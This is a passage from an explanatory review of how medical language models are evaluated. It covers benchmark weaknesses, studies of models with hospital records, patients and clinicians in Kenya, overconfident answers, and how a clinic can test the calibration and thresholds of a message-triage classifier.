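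This also affects token probability as a measure of confidence. The four options' probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1 even if all four are wrong, so at least one wrong answer gets 25% confidence or more.

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, repeated the test on 17 models, including GPT-5.2, using MedQA, MedMCQA and difficult cases from the medical journal *JAMA*. When the options for the *JAMA* cases were three wrong answers and "None of the Above", GPT-5.2 chose correctly about 50% of the time and GPT-4o about 30%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

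The wording of the last option strongly affected how often GPT-5.2 chose it. The model chose the option about half the time when the wording was "None of the Above", 25% of the time when it was "I don't know", and 20% when it was "I need assistance". When Guo and colleagues offered both "None of the Above" and "I don't know", GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" in fewer than 1% of cases. A clinic that relies on a model to decline questions would have to test the exact wording it plans to use.

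Guo and colleagues also report that larger models have a wider "humility deficit", the gap between accuracy on ordinary questions and success at rejecting wrong answers. Some of this widening follows from higher accuracy alone. A model that guesses at random among four options gets 25% on both tests and has no gap. A model that gets 80% on ordinary questions and rejects wrong answers 25% of the time has a gap of 55 points, even though it rejects them just as often. A wider gap therefore does not show that larger models are worse at rejecting wrong answers, but it does mean that their exam scores overstate this ability by more.

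### Questions that defeat familiar patterns

*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* used 100 new questions that pair a familiar clue with a fact that overrides it. In one, a patient takes a blood thinner, which would normally raise the possibility of bleeding in the brain, but the patient has no brain. In 53 of the questions, one option was to seek more information.

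Five physicians averaged 66% on these questions. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, got 52%, and o1 got 48%. To measure the overconfidence described earlier, the researchers asked each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by a few days, and recorded how often the answers agreed. Accuracy and Brier scores were much better on a set of ordinary clinical questions, so testing on standard questions alone would not have revealed the failure.

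There were 20 questions, out of 100, that most of the physicians got wrong. DeepSeek-R1 attempted each of these 15 times. It was right at least 11 times on nine of them, at most four times on eight, and five to ten times on the other three.

The physicians on the research team wrote the questions to exploit a suspected weakness, so the scores do not measure how often models would fail with ordinary patients. The researchers accept that the cases in the questions are unlikely in practice. They also say they have not yet validated the questions as a measure of inflexible thinking, so their test, like MedQA, lacks evidence of construct validity.

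Some of the same researchers later obtained a result more favourable to models. In *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026), six leading models from November 2025 wrote 300 new exam questions in the usual style. The researchers found no copies or near copies of these questions in MedQA, MedMCQA or PubMedQA. The models scored between 85.7% and 91.7% on the new questions, which suggests that high exam scores do not depend on having seen the questions before.

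On 90 of the questions, physicians scored 85.6%. The six models had a combined score of 94.4%, with a question counted as correct if at least three of them got it right. The difference could be due to chance. The test also favours the models, because the same six models wrote the questions and voted on which were valid. If most of them shared a mistaken belief, a question with a wrong answer key could have passed the vote.

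Models can therefore do well on new exam questions and still fail when a question breaks the exam's conventions. Few medical benchmarks would reveal this. *Beyond the Leaderboard* reports that the 56 benchmarks it reviewed systematically neglected robustness (whether a model's performance survives changes to a question) and awareness of uncertainty.

### What benchmarks are good for

Benchmarks are a cheap way to rule out weak models. Nananukul and Kejriwal spent $60.60 to have twelve models answer 3,076 multiple-choice questions each. The cheapest model, Llama 3.1 8B, cost 16 cents and got 67.5% on MedQA, while the similarly sized Qwen 3.5 9B got 91.9%. A hospital that needs a small model can discard the weaker one without involving patients, and can repeat the test whenever a company updates its model.

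A benchmark ranking can also match doctors' judgements. In June 2026, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, published a comparison in *Nature Medicine* of three general models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) and two products built for doctors (OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI). The general models did better on MedQA and on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations.

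According to the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026), a reviewer objected that the models might have seen both public benchmarks in training. In the study's first version, an OpenAI model also graded answers to an OpenAI benchmark on which another OpenAI model was one of the best performers. To address these problems, the researchers replaced the grader with a panel of three models from different companies and added 100 real questions that clinicians had put to the hospital's own version of GPT.

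Twelve physicians rated the answers to these questions from 1 to 4 without knowing which system had written them. The general models averaged between 3.52 and 3.62, compared with 3.24 for OpenEvidence and 3.17 for UpToDate. All twelve physicians ranked the general models above the two clinical products.

The same group of systems scored higher on both the benchmarks and the blinded ratings, which is some evidence of criterion validity. This evidence covers only a few systems, and the questions came from clinicians who had chosen to ask a general model, so the questions may suit such models. In *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), MIT researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi points out that general models also have an advantage because they write more fluently.

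The result is also in dispute. Spichak reports that OpenEvidence asked the journal to retract the paper and alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, while Oermann stands by the study and says its authors disclosed their relevant interests. A later preprint found that OpenEvidence did better than general models, but the company helped collect the data and paid the physicians who rated the answers.

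Neither comparison measured what happened to patients. The NYU study found no significant difference between systems in harmful content, but 100 questions are too few to detect rare harms. If a system gave a dangerous answer to one in 200 questions, a 100-question test would have about a 60% chance of finding none.

Alaa and colleagues want to keep benchmarks but validate them before using them to judge models. Hospitals would compare public benchmarks with their own records and publish only the results, so no patient data would leave the hospital. Researchers could then choose the benchmarks that best predicted performance in hospitals like theirs.

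Zhang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, that benchmarks should be used only to select candidates for further testing. Deciding whether to deploy a system would require other evidence, such as prospective studies, which follow its performance as people use it. They wrote in an earlier abstract that benchmarks "often tell us very little about deployment readiness", but in the later one that benchmarks "fundamentally cannot establish" it.

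*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) argues that every benchmark, however well designed, relies on assumptions it cannot test, such as that the outcome it measures resembles the one that matters to patients. For example, better questions would still not show whether a doctor acts on the model's correct answer.

Even using a benchmark only to screen models can lead to errors in both directions. Zhang and colleagues note that many models with top benchmark scores have failed at seemingly related clinical tasks, while others with modest scores have brought clinical benefits. A hospital that considered only the highest scorers could therefore reject a system that would have helped its patients.

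## What happens when models meet real records, patients and clinicians?

Few studies of medical language models involve patients. *Large language models in healthcare* (Ferreira and Rosa, 2026) reviewed 78 studies from searches up to April 2026. Of these, 52 used only benchmarks or past records. Only nine put a model into real clinical work, and six were controlled trials.

A correct answer helps a patient only if the model gets the facts it needs and someone acts on its reply. Exams don't test either condition. Studies that do test them mostly measure accuracy, errors and outcomes rather than calibration, so they are evidence about clinical validity and clinical utility.

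### Gathering the facts from hospital records

Unlike an exam question, which supplies the facts, a real case requires a doctor to decide which facts to look for. Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, tested whether models could do this. They used the records of 2,400 emergency patients with abdominal pain who had appendicitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel) or pancreatitis. A model first read the history of the patient's illness. It could then request a physical examination, blood tests or scans, and the software returned the findings from the record. When it stopped requesting information, it gave a diagnosis and a treatment plan.

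Privacy rules barred the researchers from sending the records to companies such as OpenAI, so they tested open models from the Llama 2 family. Llama 2 Chat was right in 58.8% of cases when it had all the findings from the start and 45.5% when it had to ask for them. The accuracy of two related models fell from 67.8% to 54.9% and from 65.1% to 53.9%.

Four doctors were given all the findings for 80 of the patients and asked to diagnose them. Three German doctors in training averaged 87.5%, and a more senior American doctor scored 92.5%. The models scored 16 to 25 points lower than the doctors on average. The doctors did not have to request the findings, so the study does not show how well they would have done that.

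Some of the models' failures were elementary. Llama 2 had matched ChatGPT on medical exam questions, but Llama 2 Chat classified only about half of high blood test results as high when given the normal range. Another model's accuracy on cholecystitis fell by 10.6 points when it was asked for the "main diagnosis" instead of the "final diagnosis".

Those results are now out of date. In November 2026, some of the same researchers published a larger test in *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues, 2026). It covers 10,000 admissions and 19 diseases, and a model has to specify each examination or test it requests, such as an examination of the abdomen or a troponin test (a blood test for heart damage). The larger models gave the right diagnosis in 82% to 88% of cases, while Qwen3.5 2B, a very small model, did so in 51.3%. The two tests use different patients and diseases, so the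 rise in accuracy since 2024 doesn't measure progress alone, but it is too large to dismiss.

The new evaluation is still easier in some ways than diagnosing patients in an emergency department. A clinician chose diseases that a model could diagnose with the available tools, and software then selected admissions with enough recorded evidence. Real patients may have an unusual disease or no clear diagnosis. The records also contain results only for tests that doctors ordered. If a model requests a troponin test and receives a result, that result indicates that a doctor considered the test worth doing.

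Most of the text comes from discharge summaries, which doctors write after they know how the case turned out. Schwethelm and colleagues warn that such summaries may omit distracting observations, competing hypotheses and the doctors' uncertainty at the time. A model reading them may see a clearer case than the doctors did. The new test's results also cover only diagnostic accuracy, not the model's confidence. A model that is right in 85% of these admissions could still be badly calibrated on them, as the transfer tests between MedQA and hospital records showed.

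### Members of the public with a chatbot

A patient using a model at home has to describe the problem and interpret the reply without a doctor's help. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, studied this with 1,298 UK adults. Each participant read up to two of ten medical scenarios, written as if they were happening to the reader, then chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that had influenced their choice.

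The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group, who could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

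The models were good at identifying relevant conditions when they received the full scenario directly rather than through a participant. The table also shows how often they mentioned a relevant condition in conversation with a participant.

| Model | Relevant condition, alone | Relevant condition, in conversation | Right level of care, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
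| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants in the three chatbot groups had access to a model that could identify the condition, but at most 34.5% of the answers in any group included a relevant condition, and at most 44.2% gave the right level of care. The control group, who used their usual sources, chose the right level of care about as often. They had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition, which implies that they named one a little under half the time.

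Participants did not always give the model the information it needed. GPT-4o named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given the scenario directly, but only 66% of the time when a participant described it. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out necessary information. The participant mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16.

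Participants' final answers included a relevant condition at most about half as often as their conversations with the models did. On average, the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct, and participants listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct. Picking at random from the models' suggestions would have given 34% correct, so participants were barely able to tell good suggestions from bad ones.

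The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One received advice from the model to seek emergency care, and the other received advice to lie down in a dark room.

The scoring may exaggerate the gap between models and users in identifying conditions. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, so a model that named several had more chances to be right than a person who named one or two. This does not affect the question about the level of care, where GPT-4o and Command R+ did clearly better alone than with users, though Llama 3 did not. Even with perfect communication, many participants would have received the wrong advice, because the models alone chose the right level of care only 56% of the time on average.

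Neither exam questions nor simulated patients predicted these results. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in the scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. The researchers also replaced the participants with language models. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and did poorly on different scenarios than people did.

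None of the participants was ill. They read symptoms that doctors had already put into words, whereas a real patient has to notice them and may be frightened or in pain. But a real patient can also answer follow-up questions about details missing from a written scenario. The scenarios mainly covered common conditions, and the doctors had revised them until the right level of care was unambiguous to a professional.

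The models are also old, since the study appeared in February 2026 but used data collected between August and October 2024. A newer model might get more of the relevant information from patients by asking better questions, and might get more of its advice across to them by giving a clearer recommendation. Higher exam scores alone would not show that it did either.

### An assistant for clinicians in Kenya

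The best evidence on everyday care comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda built an assistant called AI Consult, which uses GPT-4o to review the patient's record as the clinician fills it in. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell marks advice the clinician can choose to read. A red alert interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it but can overrule it.

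*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits between January and April 2025. Penda had randomly given about half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics access to the assistant. A panel of 108 physicians reviewed the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used it. The table shows results for the main period, from March. The error rates are calculated from the published reductions.

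| Kind of error | Without the assistant | With it | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% (22% to 41%) |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1% to 19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7% to 18%) |

Over Penda's 400,000 visits a year, these gains would mean about 22,000 fewer visits with a diagnostic error and 29,000 fewer with a treatment error. Clinicians also seemed to learn from the assistant. The share of visits in which the assistant's first assessment was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the alerts, but stayed at 45% to 50% among those who could not.

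The assistant had much less effect at first. In February, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4%, which could have been chance. Clinicians using the assistant left serious alerts unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about as often as clinicians who never saw the alerts. Penda then coached its staff, appointed enthusiastic colleagues to help them, and showed each clinician how they compared with their peers. The share of visits with unresolved alerts fell to 20%. Penda had also made the software faster by then, so coaching may not explain the whole improvement.

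One weakness is that the physicians judged written records, and the assistant also encouraged clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, a typical note had about 600 characters with the assistant and 490 without it. Some of the improvement, especially in history-taking, may therefore reflect better documentation rather than better care. The physicians also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error, with agreement between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because they did not know who had used the assistant, their disagreement is more likely to have hidden part of the assistant's effect than to have created a false one.

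OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis, and most of the researchers worked for OpenAI or Penda.

Patients whose clinicians had the assistant did not report clearly better results. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of them said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients. The difference could be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call. Visits with the assistant also took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 minutes without it.

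Staff filed 12 safety reports, none of which involved harm caused by the assistant's advice. One patient died in each group. One was a young adult with chest pain whose clinician had no access to the assistant, which was running silently and had produced several red alerts. The other was an infant with low oxygen whose clinician had access, but the software was not yet displaying alerts reliably.

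### Better records, similar outcomes

In a later trial in the same network, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned hospital or emergency care, and being harmed by a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. Physicians who did not know the patient's group decided which cases counted.

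Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the assistant group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). But after the researchers adjusted for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the assistant. The 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the difference was not statistically significant.

The raw and adjusted results probably point in opposite directions because the proportion of patients in the assistant group varied between clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the assistant and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at clinics where the assistant group was larger, the raw figures make the assistant look worse than it is.

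The trial's results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more, so they do not show that the assistant has no effect on patients. The researchers had planned for enough patients to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%. Detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.8% with the same power would take about 146,000 patients, even before allowing for similarities among patients of the same clinician.

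When experts reviewed 2,000 of the visits again, the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high in the assistant group for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. The assistant had no detectable effect on whether clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly or on how they managed high blood pressure and malnutrition. Spending on antibiotics was 15 US cents lower per patient in the assistant group, and running the model cost only 4 cents. The researchers had not planned the spending analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main results. Unlike in the earlier study, consultations took about the same time in both groups.

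Most errors that reviewers find in records may have no effect that patients notice within two weeks. In the 2025 study, physicians found treatment errors in more than half of visits without the assistant, but only 4.3% of patients who answered the follow-up call were not feeling better. Someone with a cold will usually recover with or without an antibiotic. Prescribing one is still an error, because it wastes money and encourages resistant bacteria.

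Patients may prefer some treatment errors. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate medicines later sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Some patients may have expected a prescription and been satisfied when they got one. Researchers who rely on patients' reports can therefore miss real improvements in care, and they cannot tell from a chart review whether anyone recovered sooner.

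Clinicians in the trial often did not follow the assistant's advice in full. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel considered the clinicians' response justified in only 28% of cases, a problem that a more accurate model would not have solved.

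Other randomised trials have since tested language models in specialist medicine. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O’Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) compared usual care with care assisted by AMIE, an experimental Google system. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) studied the diagnosis of kidney disease. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied patients on their way to a specialist. A benefit in one of these settings would not necessarily carry over to another, because the tasks and the people using the model differ.

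### How people respond to a model's confidence

AI Consult's colours are somewhat like a confidence score, but they also reflect how serious a problem would be. Korom and colleagues compared the colour at the end of each visit with the physicians' ratings, including visits in which the clinician could not see the colours.

| Kind of error | Error rate, red | Error rate, yellow | Error rate, green |
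|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 33% | 23% | 15% |
| Choice of tests | 29% | 33% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |

The colours separated better visits from worse ones for history-taking, diagnosis and treatment, but not for the choice of tests. A third of visits with a green tick still had a treatment error, so a clinician who took green to mean "correct" would have been overconfident. Clinicians also made little use of the colours until Penda coached them.

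Chatbots' stated confidence can be much less informative. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, Shin, Park and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o mini, Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 2,000 questions of the kind patients ask about their scan reports. Each model answered every question twice, with and without details such as the patient's age and sex, and rated its confidence from 1 to 10. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded the 12,000 answers, and radiologists checked a tenth of them.

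The models gave high confidence, at least 8 out of 10, to most of their clinically significant errors.

| Model | Clinically significant errors | With confidence of 8 or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 113 | 106 (93.8%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 16 (61.5%) |
| Grok 4 | 7 | 7 (100%) |

Together, the models made 129 of their 146 errors (88.4%) with high confidence. The paper's abstract gives the total as 131, which does not match the counts for the individual models.

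The models reported high confidence in nearly all their answers, so the 88.4% doesn't show that they were especially confident when they were wrong. The published rates imply that about 99% of GPT-4o mini's answers had a confidence of 8 or more. A patient who saw a 9 would have learned almost nothing from it, since about one in six of that model's high-confidence answers was wrong, ambiguous or incomplete.

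Claude's low confidence scores were more useful. Only about 3% of its answers had confidence below 8, but these included 10 of its 26 clinically significant errors. A hospital that sent those answers to a radiologist would have caught more than a third of these errors. The exact share is uncertain because there were so few errors, and all three models are now old.

Shin and colleagues did not show the answers to patients, so their study does not measure how many people would have believed the errors. It does give some evidence of how experts respond to a well-argued text. The radiologists first graded answers without seeing the grading model's scores. For 65 disputed answers, they then read the model's reasons and decided together on a final grade. Agreement among them rose from 0.13 to 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and they overruled the model in only six cases.

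The researchers see this as a way to catch errors that specialists miss, and in some cases the model had identified a real omission. But a fluent argument can persuade experts even when it is wrong, and the study had no separate check on the final grades. Part of the model's 90.5% agreement with those grades is therefore agreement with experts it had influenced.

People without medical training have even less knowledge to check a model's answer against. When Bean and colleagues asked participants to explain their choices, one said that "the AI seemed pretty confident". That is a single remark, but it fits the finding that participants could hardly tell the chatbots' correct suggestions from the incorrect ones.

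Calibration alone would not have helped them, since a chatbot could be calibrated by giving every suggestion 34% confidence, the share that were correct. Confidence would have to be higher for the correct suggestions, and people would have to act on the difference. Neither the Oxford study nor the Kenyan ones tested this. Testing it would require a trial in which everyone sees the same answers but only some people see calibrated confidence, and researchers count how often each group accepts a wrong answer or rejects a right one.

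## How should confidence in medical text classification be assessed before use?

Suppose a clinic wants software to flag urgent patient messages so that a nurse reads them first. The developer supplies a classifier that gives each message a probability of being urgent, and reports that it performed well elsewhere. The clinic still has to check whether those probabilities are accurate for its own patients.

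Cerebral, a US company that provides mental health care online, has published much of what such a test involves. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) describes the company's message classifier. A filter of 275 words and phrases picks out messages that might come from a patient in crisis, and a simple statistical model then gives each of those a probability. Before the classifier was introduced, staff took more than nine hours on average to respond to messages. With it, the median time until a specialist reviewed a flagged message was 8 to 13 minutes, depending on the day. Comparing an average with a median exaggerates the gain if a few replies were very slow, but most of it is probably real. The study did not measure whether patients fared better.

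### The label, the decision and the person who acts

Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues (2026) write in *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* that "urgent" has no accepted definition outside emergency medicine. Clinicians' ideas of urgency vary with their specialty, experience and location. The researchers worked with a team of clinicians to develop a six-level scale, from "emergency attention needed" to "no medical attention needed". A clinic could adopt such a scale, but it would still have to choose the level at which a message counts as urgent.

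A usable label specifies an action and a time limit, such as "a nurse should phone this patient within an hour". Cerebral's label indicated whether a message warranted attention from a crisis specialist because of possible suicidal or homicidal thoughts, domestic violence or self-injury. Ambiguous messages, such as "I need help", counted as crises.

The clinic also has to decide who receives the flag. According to *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (2026), medical assistants or care coordinators usually read messages first. If they cannot give medical advice, a flag sent to them only gets the message read sooner, and it then has to wait in another queue.

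What happens to unflagged messages matters just as much. Staff at Cerebral still read them in the usual way, so a missed crisis led to a delayed response. If software closed unflagged messages automatically, a patient in crisis might get no reply.

A clinic that only wants to sort its inbox by urgency needs good ranking, not calibrated probabilities. Gatto and colleagues trained models to choose the more urgent of two messages. On real messages, the best model chose correctly in 92% of pairs that were at least four levels apart on the urgency scale, but in only 72% of pairs less than two levels apart. To decide which messages a nurse must read before the end of the day, the clinic also needs a threshold.

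### From costs to a threshold

Let *p* be the probability that a message is urgent, C_FP the cost of a needless review (a false positive) and C_FN the cost of missing an urgent message (a false negative). Flagging the message costs (1 − *p*) × C_FP on average, and leaving it costs *p* × C_FN. Flagging is therefore the better choice when

$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP} + C_{FN}}$$

If missing an urgent message is 19 times as bad as a needless review, the threshold for review is 1/20, or 5%. Among messages with exactly a 5% probability of being urgent, a nurse would read 19 that were not urgent for each one that was, so the harm from 19 needless reviews would equal the harm from missing one urgent message.

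Software that simply reports the more likely label has a threshold of 50%, which is right only if the two errors are equally bad.

How much weight to give false alarms relative to missed cases is a value judgement. Swaminathan and colleagues asked six clinicians, business leaders and data scientists how many false alarms they would review to avoid missing one crisis. After discussion, the group settled on 20, which gives a threshold of 1/21, or 4.8%. Patients might have chosen a higher number. The medical group SCPMG also let its message classifier raise more false alarms about serious symptoms, even though this lowered its scores on standard measures, according to TechTarget's *NLP patient portal add-on helps docs read messages faster*.

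The formula treats every extra review as equally burdensome. But a nurse with too many flagged messages falls behind, and urgent messages then wait behind ones that didn't need review. A clinic may therefore also need to cap the workload.

In *In-Domain Supervised Pathology Report Classification*, Hands, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared three versions of a classifier at Kentucky's cancer registry. The classifier picks out pathology reports containing a cancer the registry must record. They chose the version that missed the fewest of these reports while wrongly flagging less than 10% of the others. It missed 0.3% and wrongly flagged 9.7%. Another version missed 0.2% but wrongly flagged 12.8%, which means very roughly 50 more needless reviews for each additional report found.

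The registry produced these versions by changing how heavily training penalised each kind of error. Weighting errors this way shifts a classifier's probabilities, so a clinic would have to recalibrate them before applying the cost formula.

### Why average calibration error can mislead

With a 5% threshold, an error in a message's predicted probability matters only if it puts the message on the wrong side of 5%. Suppose a clinic receives 10,000 messages of three kinds and tests two classifiers, X and Y.

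| Messages | Actually urgent | Probability from X | Probability from Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 800 | 10% | 4% | 10% |
| 200 | 90% | 90% | 60% |

X has a lower expected calibration error than Y, at 0.005 against 0.006, and both would look excellent. But X leaves the middle group unflagged and misses 170 of the 350 urgent messages, while Y flags that group and misses 90. A nurse still reads the most urgent messages under Y, even though its probabilities for them are 30 points too low.

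The problem barely affects average error because nearly all messages have predicted probabilities far from the threshold. So alongside any average, the clinic should report how many of the messages with predicted probabilities near the threshold, say 3% to 8%, were urgent.

### A sample that matches the inbox

The clinic should test the classifier on every message it would receive in use over a set period, including nights and weekends. This sample has the true prevalence of urgent messages and the usual mix of thank-you notes, refill requests and appointment questions.

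Swaminathan and colleagues tested their classifier on a sample enriched with crisis messages to save labelling time, and on a month of live messages.

| | Enriched sample | All messages, October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 481 | 102,471 |
| Share that were crises | 33% | 0.5% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.975 |
| Non-crises past the keyword filter that it left unflagged | 12% | 97% |
| Flagged messages that were crises | 35% | 66% |
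| Calibration slope | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| Calibration intercept | 0.43 | −1.43 |

On the enriched sample, the classifier seemed almost unable to recognise non-crisis messages. To find more crises, the researchers had included messages that patients sent in the week before a known crisis. Many of these came from people in distress but were not crises, so they were harder to distinguish from crises than ordinary messages were.

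The researchers suggest that the lower share of crises in the live sample also raised the AUROC. They report that the AUROC fell to 0.82 when they randomly removed live non-crisis messages until the shares matched. Random removal should leave the AUROC about the same, because the AUROC measures how often a random crisis message scores higher than a random non-crisis message, which does not depend on how many there are of each. The reported fall therefore probably has another cause.

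A test sample that has already been filtered can distort results in a less obvious way. Kentucky's registry began with a classifier trained in Seattle, where its accuracy was 98.6%. Hands and colleagues tested it on about 418,000 Kentucky reports chosen to resemble those the registry receives, and it wrongly flagged 18% of the reports that should have been left out. On the subset that staff had labelled, it wrongly flagged 82% of such reports. Staff had labelled only reports that this classifier or an earlier filter had let through, so the subset lacked most of the reports the classifier had correctly rejected. A clinic that tests only on messages staff have already escalated would have the same problem.

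### How many messages?

Suppose clinicians check 300 unflagged messages and find that none is urgent. The true rate of urgent messages could still be about 1%, because a sample of 300 would then contain none about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049). In general, if a sample of *n* cases contains no errors, the upper 95% bound on the error rate is about 3/*n*.

Even if only 1% of unflagged messages are crises, that rate can be far too high when urgent messages are rare. At Cerebral, the classifier left about 101,700 October messages unflagged. If 1% of them had been crises, it would have missed about 1,000, nearly twice as many as staff found that month. Even if a check of 3,000 unflagged messages found no crises, the classifier could still have missed about 100.

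Checking calibration near the threshold also takes many messages. To estimate a 5% rate to within 2 percentage points, the clinic needs about 460 messages with predictions close to 5%. If 3% of its messages have such predictions, it has to collect about 15,000 in total.

Instead of labeling every message, clinicians could label those with a predicted probability above 1% and a random tenth of the rest, then count each message in that tenth ten times. The clinic can then estimate the true prevalence because it knows each message's chance of selection. Cerebral's enriched sample could not be corrected so simply, because it depended on which crises staff had recorded.

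Messages from the same patient tend to resemble one another, so they provide less information than the same number of messages from different patients. Cerebral's 102,471 messages came from 32,803 patients. The published confidence intervals for sensitivity and specificity were calculated as if every message were independent, so they are probably too narrow.

Treating several answers to the same question as independent can make a confidence threshold too lenient. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026), a study of medical images, used five models to answer each question and sought a threshold above which, with 95% certainty, no more than 20% of answers would be wrong. For one confidence measure, treating all five answers to a question as independent allowed 26.9% of answers to be accepted, compared with 6.0% when each question counted as a single observation. On new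 questions, the more lenient threshold exceeded the 20% limit, with an average error rate of 20.9%, compared with 9.1% for the stricter one.

The clinic should calculate bootstrap intervals by drawing patients at random and keeping all of each patient's messages together.

### Independent labels

Two clinicians should label each message without seeing the classifier's output or each other's answer, and a third should settle disagreements. Hands and colleagues did this for 600 pathology reports, half of which the registry had labelled as reportable. One reviewer found 247 reportable reports and the other 219. The final count was 239, and 62 of the registry's 300 positive labels were wrong, but only one of its 300 negative labels was.

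The original labels came from staff who worked quickly and kept anything doubtful. The classifier trained on these labels reproduced this tendency, flagging 61 of the 62 mislabelled reports. The published results count those as correct, which makes its false alarms look rarer than they are. The results also overstate how often it misses reports. When the researchers read 30 of its apparent misses, they found nothing reportable in 26.

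Wrong labels distort calibration estimates even more when urgent messages are rare. If 0.5% of messages are truly urgent and clinicians wrongly mark 1% of the others as urgent, two thirds of the "urgent" labels will be wrong. A classifier with perfect probabilities would then appear to underestimate the risk by a factor of three.

Disagreement between clinicians belongs in the results, but percentage agreement is a poor way to report it. Cerebral's three labellers all gave the same label to 92.8% of 300 messages, but two people who each marked a random 3% of messages as urgent would agree on 94% of all messages. A more useful figure is how often the second clinician also marks a message as urgent when the first one does.

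During Cerebral's live test, the specialists who labelled flagged messages knew that the classifier had flagged them. The researchers assumed that unflagged messages were not crises unless staff later reported one. Both choices favour the classifier, although company policy required staff to report every crisis they found. The paper also gives two counts of crises that the keyword filter removed, 4 in the text and 28 in a table. The filter let through 99% of crises by the first count and 95% by the second.

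### Calibration intercept and slope

With labels in hand, the clinic can plot the predicted probability of "urgent" against the share of messages that were urgent. Two numbers summarise the plot. They come from fitting the formula

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{urgent})}{1-P(\text{urgent})} = a + b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

to the labelled messages. This is the formula for Platt scaling, used here to describe the errors in the probabilities instead of correcting them. With perfect calibration, the intercept *a* is 0 and the slope *b* is 1.

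A slope below 1 means the probabilities are too extreme. With a slope of 0.48 and an intercept of 0, about 20% of messages given a 5% probability of being urgent would be urgent, and only about 80% of those given a 95% probability. A slope above 1 means the probabilities are not extreme enough.

The intercept measures whether the probabilities are too high or too low overall. Statisticians usually estimate it with the slope fixed at 1. A negative intercept means the probabilities are too high. Cerebral's intercept in live use was −1.43, which multiplies the odds by 0.24, so a predicted risk of 20% corresponds to a real risk of about 6%.

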